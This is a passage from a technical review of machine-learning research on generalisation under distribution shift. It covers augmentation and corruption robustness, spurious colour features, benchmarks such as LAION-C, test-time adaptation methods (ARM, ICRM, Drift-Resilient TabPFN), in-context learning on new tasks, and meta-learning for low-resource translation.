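In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) used a network's features to measure how similar augmentations and corruptions are, because two kinds of noise can look alike to a person and still have little in common for a network. They had noticed that some augmentations help with corruptions they don't contain. Networks trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, handled motion blur much better than a network trained on clean pictures, while colour changes gave no such benefit. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

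Their measure starts from a network that has trained on ordinary pictures. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for picture $x$. The average change that a transform $t$ makes to this list describes the transform:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

An augmentation scheme produces many random transforms. Its distance from a corruption $c$ is

$$\min_{a \in A} \big\| f(a) - \bar f_c \big\|,$$

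where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transforms from the scheme and $\bar f_c$ is the average description of the corruption. The formula uses the closest transform because a few relevant examples can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until there was almost no impulse noise left in the mixture.

They trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic transforms, five geometric and four of colour. They then tested every network on 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and changes of contrast. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on combinations closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Distance predicted error poorly for changes in brightness.

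AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a network on a wide variety of distortions by applying random chains of common transforms to copies of a picture and blending the copies. To test how well such training generalises, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of 15 corruptions. They adjusted the severity so that a network trained with ordinary augmentation made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The last column of the table shows how much of each method's improvement on ImageNet-C remained on the new corruptions.

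| Augmentation in training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, which contains several kinds of noise. On the new corruptions, it lost nearly all of its advantage, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs.

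AugMix's remaining advantage was uneven. It reduced the error from 68.6% to 43.2% on one new kind of noise, but only from 32.4% to 32.3% on pictures covered in sparkles. Without the noise and a checkerboard pattern, the average error on the other eight corruptions is 57.4% with ordinary augmentation, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. Two of the ten corruptions can therefore determine whether a method appears to work.

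Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different design or much more training data. These models did about as well on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C, or better. The new set was therefore not harder in general, and some sources of robustness may be less tied to particular distortions than augmentation is.

Robustness to artificial corruptions matters in practice only if it helps with changes in lighting, weather and cameras in real photographs. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring robustness to natural distribution shifts in image classification* (2020), and Hendrycks and colleagues, in *The many faces of robustness* (2020), both studied whether it does and, according to Mintun and colleagues, reached conflicting conclusions. The disagreement could come from differences between the datasets, since robustness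 should carry over when the artificial corruptions resemble the real ones but not otherwise. That explanation fits the results on artificial corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it on real photographs.

### Varying a colour, and varying what it predicts

Whether robustness carries over depends on more than the distance between distortions. A dataset can contain many colours and still give a network no reason to stop relying on colour. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, showed how much this matters using handwritten digits from 1 to 9. Each digit appeared in its own colour in 80% of its training pictures, so 3s, for example, were mostly red and 5s mostly bright green.

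The experimenters made two training sets that differed only in the remaining 20% of pictures. In one set, these digits had ten *different* colours, none of which was the usual colour of any digit. In the other, they had *recombined* colours, that is, the usual colours of other digits, so some 5s were red. In the main test, called *systematic shift*, every digit had the usual colour of some other digit. Another test used colours that appeared in neither training set. The experimenters used pooled training on both sets.

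| Colours of the remaining 20% | Test coloured like its training set | Unseen colours | Systematic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 99.60% | 53.26% | 38.72% |
| Recombined | 98.67% | 85.05% | 97.56% |

With different colours, every red digit in training was a 3. The network could get every training picture right by going by colour if the colour was one of the nine usual ones, and by shape otherwise. That rule fails on every picture under systematic shift. The network got 38.72% of those pictures right, so it must have used shape to some extent, but relying on colour often led it to the wrong answer.

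With recombined colours, a red digit is a 3 only 80% of the time, if the digits are equally common and the recombined colours are spread evenly. Shape remains reliable for the other 20%, so training now pushes the network away from colour. For training to discourage the network from using a spurious feature, that feature has to fail somewhere in the training data, as in the example with three features and two domains.

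Only one of the networks had therefore encountered systematic shift in training, although both had trained on digits in varied colours. More surprisingly, learning that colour can mislead helped more with unseen colours than seeing more colours in training did. Accuracy on colours absent from both training sets was 32 points higher after training on the second set, which had only nine colours, than after training on the first, which had nineteen.

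A different training algorithm could also make up for the less helpful data. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network briefly, used its behaviour to guess which pictures had the usual colours, and then added a loss penalty that was high when the network's average predictions for a digit differed between the two groups. For the training set with different colours, this raised accuracy under systematic shift from 38.72% to 98.48%. The pictures in unusual colours contained evidence that shape was enough to identify a digit, but pooled training had not used it.

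The improvement was much smaller on more realistic pictures. When the experimenters pasted photographs of objects such as boats and dogs onto scenes that usually went with them, the penalty raised accuracy on mismatched scenes only from 29.18% to 36.25%. On test pictures with the usual scenes, accuracy fell from 81.06% to 75.00%.

These figures depend on how the experimenters chose the hyperparameters, and comparing those choices tests transfer directly. In the digit experiment, accuracy under systematic shift was 58.18% when they chose the penalty's settings using ordinary digits. It rose to 97.54% when they used digits in new colours, even though none of those digits had another digit's usual colour. Settings chosen using one kind of shift therefore worked for another, though both shifts involved colour. The benefit was less complete for objects on plain coloured backgrounds, where accuracy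 was 38.85% when they chose settings using new colours and 51.62% when they also included mismatched colours.

### Why a method can work for one shift and fail for another

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to look for a method that handles any kind of shift. They describe each picture by attributes, one of which is the label. For example, in a picture of a coloured shape, the label might be the shape and the other attribute the colour. In the test data, all combinations of attributes are equally common. The training data depart from this in one of three ways.

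- In *spurious correlation*, colour and shape go together in training. An extreme case appears in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which uses the same three shifts: every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue.
- In *low-data drift*, some colours are rare in training.
- In *unseen data shift*, some colours never occur in training, although at least two others do.

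In unseen data shift, the test data come from a new domain of a kind already seen in training. For the other two shifts, the experimenters added varying numbers of the missing or rare combinations to the training data.

They compared 19 methods on six datasets, including pictures of simple shapes, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. The methods covered network designs, hand-designed and learned augmentation, pretraining, and domain-generalisation algorithms such as IRM. Unlike MLDG, none of them optimised for performance on held-out domains.

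No method was best under all three shifts. CycleGAN was the most consistent under spurious correlation. It is a network that learns to change an attribute of an image, such as turning a red heart blue, so it can supply combinations missing from the training data. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent under low-data drift. Pretraining and standard augmentation ranked highest overall under unseen data shift, but a vision transformer or even a simple network without convolutions did best on the wildlife photographs. Randomly changing colours was essential on two of the artificial datasets but harmful on the tissue slides.

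Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over pooled training. Most of that progress came from pretraining and augmentation, which DomainBed had already included in its baseline, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. As in DomainBed, the domain-generalisation algorithms rarely did much better than ordinary augmentation.

These experiments train a new model for each shift, so they test whether a method suits several shifts but not whether a model that has learned to handle one shift can handle another. Their results still lower the chance that a single training procedure will make models robust in general.

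Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) give a mathematical reason for this in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Many algorithms require the network's features to be independent of some attribute, so that a change in the attribute can't affect the answer. The right form of independence depends on why the attribute and the label are related.

Suppose the label determines the colour, so that 7s are usually red and 3s usually green. Any feature that separates 7s from 3s will then also be related to colour. An algorithm that requires features to be independent of colour therefore discards useful information about shape. It should require independence only within each label, so that among the 7s, for example, the features do not depend on colour.

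Now suppose that patients at all hospitals are equally ill, but one hospital diagnoses a disease more readily than the others and also prints a mark on its X-rays. The real signs of disease are then unrelated to the mark overall. Among patients with the diagnosis, however, those with the mark tend to have weaker signs, because their hospital needed less evidence. The right requirement here is therefore independence overall rather than within each label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no fixed independence requirement is correct for every such case.

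They also tested two shifts at once by changing both the colour and the rotation of digits. The link between colour and label varied from one training domain to another, while rotation varied independently of the label. There were two classes, so guessing would score 50%. MMD makes features similar across all domains, and conditional MMD does so among examples with the same label. CACM, their own method, sets a requirement for each attribute based on how the engineer says it is related to the label.

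| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Conditional MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

All five methods handled rotation about equally well, but for every method except CACM, this did not carry over to colour. When only colour shifted, IRM did better than pooled training but no better than guessing. When both shifted, every method except CACM did worse than guessing, and CACM scored 16 points lower than with colour alone. CACM's advantage also depends on correct knowledge of the shift, which the engineer can sometimes infer from the data but otherwise has to supply.

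Two shifts together don't always reduce performance more than one alone. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) reports that patterns unseen in training can make a model rely less on spurious features, based on experiments that included skin-cancer images. The models had also learned robust features, but they used the spurious ones when a test image contained them. Testing shifts separately is therefore an unreliable way to predict how a model will perform when they are combined.

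### Recent vision models on new distortions

The networks in Geirhos's experiment trained on a modest set of pictures and a few artificial distortions. But models pretrained on web collections have already trained on blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests them on new kinds of shift. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

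The LAION-C paper checked that its distortions were unusual by comparing the features of the distorted pictures with those of pictures from LAION. LAION-C's distance from LAION was about 70, and ImageNet-C's was about 40, on a standard measure of distance between sets of pictures. This supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, though it can't rule out that the training data contained a few similar pictures.

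The test had 16 categories, as in Geirhos's experiment, but the distortions and most of the categories were different. The best model, a large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%, while a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The 19 human participants averaged 47.0%, and the best of them averaged 55.2%, so the strongest models were no longer behind people on unfamiliar distortions.

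Models that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well on LAION-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both benchmarks. This is evidence that robustness to common corruptions correlates with robustness to strange ones. It doesn't show that training on common corruptions caused the robustness to strange ones, because the models also differed in size, design and training data. Wiles and colleagues note that Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern between ordinary image datasets, where better models also generalised better.

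The relationship is incomplete, since models that score about the same on one distortion can differ widely on another. Two large transformers, a CLIP model and BEiT-v2, scored 52.6% and 52.4% on mosaics, but 98.6% and 70.2% on the grid of light and dark squares. Some models also recognised objects hidden almost entirely behind other shapes, probably from what remained of the background.

Li, Klein and colleagues also trained one model on the distortions themselves. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for much higher accuracy, but the model's broad earlier training had not taught it to use that information. Because the extra training covered all six distortions, the results don't measure how well training on five would carry over to the sixth. Repeating Geirhos's test with LAION-C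 and a current model would measure that.

### Number, resemblance and coverage

In the controlled experiments, the number of training shifts didn't reliably predict transfer. Training on eight types of picture didn't prepare a network for a ninth, and training on nineteen colours prepared a network less well than training on nine. But a larger number of shifts raises the chance that one of them is relevant. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few augmentations similar to the test shift reduced error much more than adding many dissimilar ones increased it, so a broad mixture does little harm when the engineer doesn't know which shifts to expect.

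Similarity between shifts predicted transfer better, provided it was measured using a network's features. For spurious features, transfer depended most on whether the factor that later changed had already varied in its relation to the label in training. This made a difference of 59 points in the digit experiment, the largest effect of the three, although the evidence comes from one factor in an artificial dataset. Both findings support choosing training shifts that are relevant to the expected use, which is difficult when the next shift is unknown.

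Mintun and colleagues describe the problem much as the LessWrong commenter did. They treat the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set, and point out that both are tiny. Several augmentation methods use around ten basic transforms, and ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions. They recommend holding out whole kinds of corruption, some for choosing between methods and others for the final test.

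## Models trained on synthetic shifts that learn how to adapt

The networks that failed on an unfamiliar kind of noise had to label each picture by itself. A person given several pictures with the same strange noise could look through them first and work out what the noise does. A model can do something similar if it receives other inputs from the new domain and has learned to use them. Training then improves a procedure for adjusting to a domain, whereas most of the methods so far look for fixed weights that suit every domain.

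### Practice at adjusting without labels

*Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or an "a" with a hook on top. A model that sees only this character has to give the same answer for every writer, and 2 is the better guess because that reading is more common in the training data. But if the same person's other 2s have no loops, the character is more likely to be an "a".

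*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) trains models to make such adjustments. Like the blood-cell classifier of Blanchard and colleagues, the ARM model takes unlabelled data from the new domain as a second input. Each training episode has five steps.

1. Pick one training domain at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw a batch of $K$ examples from it, for instance 50 characters.
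3. Let an adaptation model read the characters without their labels and produce adjusted weights for the classifier.
4. Classify the same characters with the adjusted weights and compute the loss.
5. Use the gradient of that loss to update both the classifier's original weights and the adaptation model.

If $g$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $h$ is the adaptation model with weights $\phi$, the objective is

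$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{domain}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right], \quad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

MLDG tests its trial update on a different domain because the finished model can't adapt to a new one. ARM's finished model can, so ARM trains it by adapting it to a domain and then having it classify examples from that same domain. Both steps can use the same characters, since the adaptation uses no labels.

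The method can help only if the inputs carry information about how to label them. In theory it should work when new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, but Zhang and colleagues also tested it on domains from outside that distribution.

The simplest version, ARM-BN, uses batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales each feature by its average and spread over a batch of images. Networks normally store these statistics during training and reuse them later. An existing method, BN adaptation, recomputes them from the test images. ARM-BN does the same but also draws each training batch from a single domain, so the network trains with one domain's statistics at a time. In another version, ARM-CML, a second network summarises each input as a list of numbers, and the classifier receives the average of these lists.

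The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over test domains, with accuracy on the worst domain in brackets. For the two sets of corrupted photographs, the networks were trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types. The handwriting test used 35 new writers.

| Test | Pooled training | BN adaptation | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writers (FEMNIST) | 80.1 (62.9) | 81.1 (66.9) | 85.7 (72.6) |
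| New corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) | 69.8 (49.6) | 79.4 (62.5) | 80.9 (71.1) |
| New corruptions (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 41.4 (19.3) | 42.8 (23.9) | 44.9 (27.7) |

New writers are new domains of a familiar kind, and most of the gain on them came from the practice episodes. Most of the new corruptions were new kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing the statistics, which a network can do without practice, accounted for 9.6 of the 11.1 points gained on average. Practice added only 1.5 points on average but 8.6 on the worst corruption. This is some evidence that practice at adapting carries over to new kinds of shift, although the networks had trained on far more corruptions than the eight types of picture in Geirhos's experiment.

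An ablation shows that each training batch has to come from a single domain. When Zhang and colleagues trained ARM-CML on batches that mixed all the domains, its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 68.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 85.7% to 81.5% on new writers. Once trained, the model needs few inputs to adapt. Although training used batches of 50, accuracy was close to its final level after 10 inputs on rotated digits and after 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C.

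### Reading earlier inputs one by one

ARM-CML averages the summaries, which can obscure the one earlier picture that would settle a hard case. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Context is Environment* by giving all the earlier inputs to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Such models can do *in-context learning*, which means they adapt to examples in their input without changing their weights. For instance, a good language model continues "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-" with "Madrid".

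In-context risk minimisation (ICRM) trains a transformer on sequences that each contain examples from one domain. The model predicts each label from the current input and all earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. In a new domain, the context grows as inputs arrive one by one.

A made-up example shows how context can help. Suppose the price of a house depends on its size and on the average income in its town, and the data list each house's size and its owner's income. A model that sees one house at a time can estimate the town's average income only from the owner's income. Because richer owners tend to have larger houses, the model attributes some of the effect of size to income, or the reverse, and its errors grow in towns where sizes vary a lot. A model that is also given data on other houses in the town can estimate the average income and get the effect of size right in every town.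 Gupta and colleagues prove a result of this form for linear models.

However, unlabelled inputs from a new domain can fall into two clusters without showing which class each cluster belongs to. The model has to infer that from how the clusters in its training domains looked. The theorem that Gupta and colleagues prove for new domains has a condition that reflects this. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and describes each domain by the centres, spreads and frequencies of its two classes. An ideal in-context procedure then makes the best possible predictions in any new domain that is closer to some training domain than to any training domain with its classes swapped. The theorem establishes only that such a procedure exists, and training might not find it.

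The experiments compared ICRM with pooled training and ARM. The last column shows results for a version of ICRM trained on sequences that mixed all the domains.

| Test | Pooled training | ARM, 100 inputs | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed ICRM, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New writers | 79.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
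| Tissue slides, new hospital | 68.6% | 59.7% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

On the handwriting data, ICRM adapts. Without context it is slightly worse than pooled training, but 100 unlabelled characters from the same writer raise its accuracy by nine points. Mixing the domains in training removes most of that gain.

The two larger leads over pooled training have some other cause. On tissue slides and corrupted photographs, ICRM was already far ahead with no other pictures from the new domain in its context, and mixing the domains in training made almost no difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learning to look for related pictures in the context also gives the network better features. The same transformer trained without context scored 50.1% on the slides, no better than guessing, and 29.7% on the corrupted photographs, so the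 network's design doesn't explain the lead. Part of the lead on the slides may be due to a weak baseline. In a separate study, the improved pooled training of Teterwak and colleagues reached 89.4% on slides from an unseen hospital, close to ICRM's 90.8%.

ARM did worse than pooled training on those two datasets. The retest appears to have used ARM-CML, the version with averaged summaries, which beat pooled training on Tiny ImageNet-C by 1.9 points in the original study. That gain evidently depends on details of the set-up, but the gain on new writers appeared in both studies.

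### Training on artificial drift

ARM and ICRM can train only on the domains in their datasets. A program that generates artificial domains removes this limit. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) used one in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* to train a model on about 30 million artificial datasets with built-in shifts. Of all the methods so far, this comes closest to training on a distribution of shifts.

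They started from TabPFN, a transformer for tables such as patient records, where each row is a patient and each column a measurement. Its developers trained it on artificial tables. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, it uses in-context learning, with the whole dataset as the context, to predict the other labels in a single pass without further training.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN works in the same way but trains on tables that change over time. To produce each table, a program follows these steps.

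1. Generate a random *causal model*, a network of quantities in which each quantity depends on its causes and on some noise. A weight on each link sets the strength of the effect.
2. Pick some of the quantities at random as the columns of the table and another as the label.
3. Select a few causal links whose weights will change over time.
4. Generate a second random causal model, which takes the time period as input and outputs the changes to those weights.
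5. For each period, apply the changes and generate some rows.

The transformer then receives the earlier periods with their labels and is trained to predict the labels in later periods. The second causal model is not trained and only generates the drift. Because this model controls all the changing links, several of them can change in related ways, as they might after a hospital replaces its equipment.

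The artificial tables contain three types of shift, alone or in combination. The mix of inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. The frequency of each label can change, as when a disease becomes more common. The relation between inputs and label can change, as when a treatment makes a symptom less dangerous. Which of these occurs depends on where the changing links lie relative to the columns and the label. This range is broader than that of the bounds of Gouk and colleagues, which cover only changes in the mix of inputs. But the tables include only drift over time in a few links, not differences between places.

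As with the invented domains of Li, Ren and colleagues, generating more tables can't reduce the mismatch between artificial drift and real drift.

### How well artificial drift prepares a model for real drift

Helli and colleagues tested the model on 18 datasets, eight synthetic and ten real. In each test, the model used data from earlier periods to predict later ones. The strongest baseline across all 18 was ordinary TabPFN with the time period as an extra column. It had the same basic design and was trained on the same number of artificial tables, but those tables had no drift, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training on shifts. Other baselines included CatBoost and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and usually do well on tables.

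The table compares Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the best baseline in each row, using data from later periods. (An AUROC of 0.5 again means guessing.)

| Datasets | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, drift-resilient | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, drift-resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.832 |
| 8 synthetic | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |

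Nearly all of the improvement in AUROC comes from the synthetic datasets. On real data, AUROC improved by 0.002, well within the reported margin of error of 0.010. Accuracy on real data rose by 2.4 points, and the model's predicted probabilities became more reliable, with average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. These gains are useful but much smaller than the combined figures suggest.

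The synthetic tests resemble the training data more closely. In one, two interlocking crescents of points rotate by 18 degrees each period. In another, three clusters of points move around and nearly collide. The model had never trained on these datasets, but it had trained on millions of others with gradual drift. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real data partly to weaker shifts in those datasets. They add that real shifts are often more complex and harder to project into the future.

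Drift-Resilient TabPFN learned to extrapolate on the synthetic data. With the moving clusters, it needed only the first four periods to predict the tenth well, and later periods added little. Ordinary TabPFN needed many more periods and did acceptably only when its training data included some close to the test period. On the crescents, Drift-Resilient TabPFN reached 98.0% in the final period, compared with published results of 96.8% and 96.5% for two methods designed for drift over time.

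On new examples from the training periods, the model was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN, with 87.9% against 88.5% over all 18 datasets. Bergman had expected his scheme to involve such a trade-off, though the difference here is within the margin of error.

The ablations support the idea that the artificial drift produced the gains. Removing a special encoding of the time period lowered accuracy only from 0.744 to 0.742. In another experiment, Helli and colleagues made the time periods in the artificial tables less accurate by moving their boundaries, merging some or adding noise. Overall, this made performance on the validation datasets worse, even though the periods in real tables are often approximate.

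The model's computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so Helli and colleagues had to use samples of some large datasets. It is also hard to tell what drift the model has detected in a table. The same team built the model, chose the real datasets and generated or selected the synthetic ones, so testing the model on other people's data is especially important.

### How many tasks a general procedure needs

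A transformer trained on many tasks could memorise them and, given a new context, pick the memorised task that fits best, rather than learn a procedure that works on new tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it does something more general.

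Each task was a list of eight numbers, $w$. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with an input $x$ and an answer $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and predicted the next answer. The experimenters drew $M$ such lists, trained the transformer only on those, and tested it on newly drawn ones. They compared its predictions with those of two known procedures.

A *matching* procedure knows the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

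$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \quad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. *Ridge regression* ignores the training tasks and estimates $w$ from the examples themselves, with a pull towards zero:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the answers.

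For example, suppose each task is defined by the slope of a line, and the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3. A new task has a slope of 5, and every example has $x = 1$ and $y = 5$. Matching the new task to a training task gives a slope of 3, the closer of the two, however many examples there are. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates 4 after one example and 4.88 after ten.

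With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the matching procedure, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, the extra examples made the transformer more like the matching procedure, while with more tasks they made it more like ridge regression and so improved its performance on new tasks.

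The turning point depends on the model. For a smaller transformer, it came at about 2,900 tasks. Adding layers, widening them or using longer lists of numbers raised it, while a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. A larger model can presumably store more tasks, so it needs a general method less.

Matching is the best procedure for the training tasks, so a transformer that minimised its training loss perfectly would never switch to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues stress that the transformer succeeds on new tasks only because it falls short of that optimum. The results also show why thousands of shifts may be too few even when they differ in only a handful of numbers. The counts don't translate directly to languages or image styles, which differ in more complicated ways but also have more in common.

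### Tasks outside the training range

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on tasks from outside the training distribution. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, which one can picture as a point on a globe. They trained the transformers on all directions within a certain angle of the north pole and tested them on directions all the way to the south pole.

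Transformers trained within an angle of less than about 120 degrees did well inside their training region and worse outside it. Those trained within a larger angle did about equally well everywhere, including close to the south pole, at least 55 degrees from any training direction. The threshold was about the same with 3 and 10 dimensions, and with 2 and 10 layers. It was about 135 degrees when the answers were noisy or the task was classification.

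Directions within 120 degrees of the north pole make up 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most directions lie near the equator. The transformers therefore had to train on nearly all directions before they handled the rest equally well. Models trained only within 45 degrees, which is less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, still partly generalised. Near the south pole, they did better than they could have by picking the closest training direction.

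Both the variety and the number of training tasks affect how well a model handles new ones. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models with different angles and with between 4 and 2,048 training tasks. Some models only memorised their training tasks, some handled new tasks inside the training region, and the rest handled new tasks everywhere. Models trained on few tasks from a wide angle did poorly even inside the region, and models trained on many tasks from a narrow angle weren't prepared for tasks on the other side of the globe.

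When given only a few examples of a task from their training region, specialised models made smaller errors than ordinary least squares, a standard general method, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. An engineer who is confident about which tasks will occur may therefore prefer a model that hasn't generalised.

Directions near the south pole lie outside the training range, but they are still directions. In the terms used for rotated digits, they are new domains of a familiar kind, like an angle of 75 degrees after training on 0 to 60. Every task in the main experiment was linear, in training and in the test. Transformers have done worse when something else changed. Goddard and colleagues report three such findings:

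- Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni changed the relation between inputs and answers, and transformers largely failed even after training on a variety of tasks.
- Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the distribution of the inputs, and transformers failed to generalise.
- Hill, Eyre and Creager tested on directions at right angles to all the training directions, and transformers failed again.

Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs in the second case were too uniform. In their own experiments, results improved, though noisily, when they varied the inputs more. This explanation is less convincing for the first case, because the training tasks there did vary and the new relation still caused failure.

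Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, propose an explanation that fits these results. They trained a GPT-2 model on some mathematical functions and tested it on others. It behaved as if it picked a type of function it knew from training and then adjusted it to the examples. Of the functions it knew, it tended to use the one with the lowest error on the new examples. Such a model can handle a new slope or direction, but it can only approximate a new type of function as closely as the types it knows allow.

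Wang and colleagues also re-examined the ability of language models to learn arbitrary new labels from a few examples, which seems to count against this view. In their experiments, models could do this only when there was no distribution shift, so it may not be evidence that a model can learn a new task.

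## Held-out languages, and the step from easy to hard material

The main example in *Half-baked alignment idea* combines a step to a new language with a step from simple to advanced writing. Researchers have tested both steps, but mostly separately.

How hard a held-out language is for a model depends on whether the language was missing from fine-tuning alone or from pretraining as well. If Hindi is missing only from fine-tuning, the model already knows some Hindi and only has to transfer a skill to it. If Hindi is missing from pretraining too, the model has to learn the language itself from whatever Hindi it sees later. Difficult material can likewise be missing from fine-tuning alone or from both stages.

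### Meta-learning across languages

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, used MAML to prepare a translation system for languages with very little training data. For each episode, they picked one of 18 European languages and drew two small samples of its sentences with English translations, one for the inner step and one for the outer objective. They then fine-tuned the system on about 600 sentences in one of five other languages.

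The table shows how the result depended on the languages used for practice. The scores are BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The last row is for a system trained on all the available data for the test language, between 90,000 and 4.5 million sentences.

| Practice languages | Romanian | Latvian | Finnish | Turkish | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 15.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
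| Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese | 18.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| German, Russian | 16.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| All six | 20.0 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| All 18 | 22.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| None, but full data for the test language | 31.8 | 15.2 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 6.0 |

With 600 sentences and no practice languages, the system scored zero. With all 18, it reached between 63% and 69% of the score in the last row for every test language. Adding languages helped throughout, but each one also added text, so the table can't separate the effect of more languages from that of more text. The choice of languages also mattered. Four Romance languages helped Romanian, another Romance language, more than German and Russian did. For the other four test languages, German and Russian alone helped more than the four Romance languages.

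Gu and colleagues tested meta-learning against a baseline that was trained on the same languages pooled together and then fine-tuned in the same way. They report that meta-learning did better in all four languages they compared, and by a wider margin when there was less fine-tuning data. The baseline soon stopped improving on the validation language and then got worse, as it overfitted to its training languages.

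The system had some information about all five test languages before it was trained to translate them. It used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, which the experimenters had computed from Wikipedia text in every language. One Turkish test sentence was about Google starting a campaign to raise 11 million dollars for refugees. Before the system had seen any Turkish translations, it produced most of the right words but wrote that a refugee fund had started the campaign. After 600 translated sentences, it got the sentence right. This fits the limit that Bergman described, since the system could get the meanings of Turkish words from the vectors but had not yet learned how to rearrange them into English.

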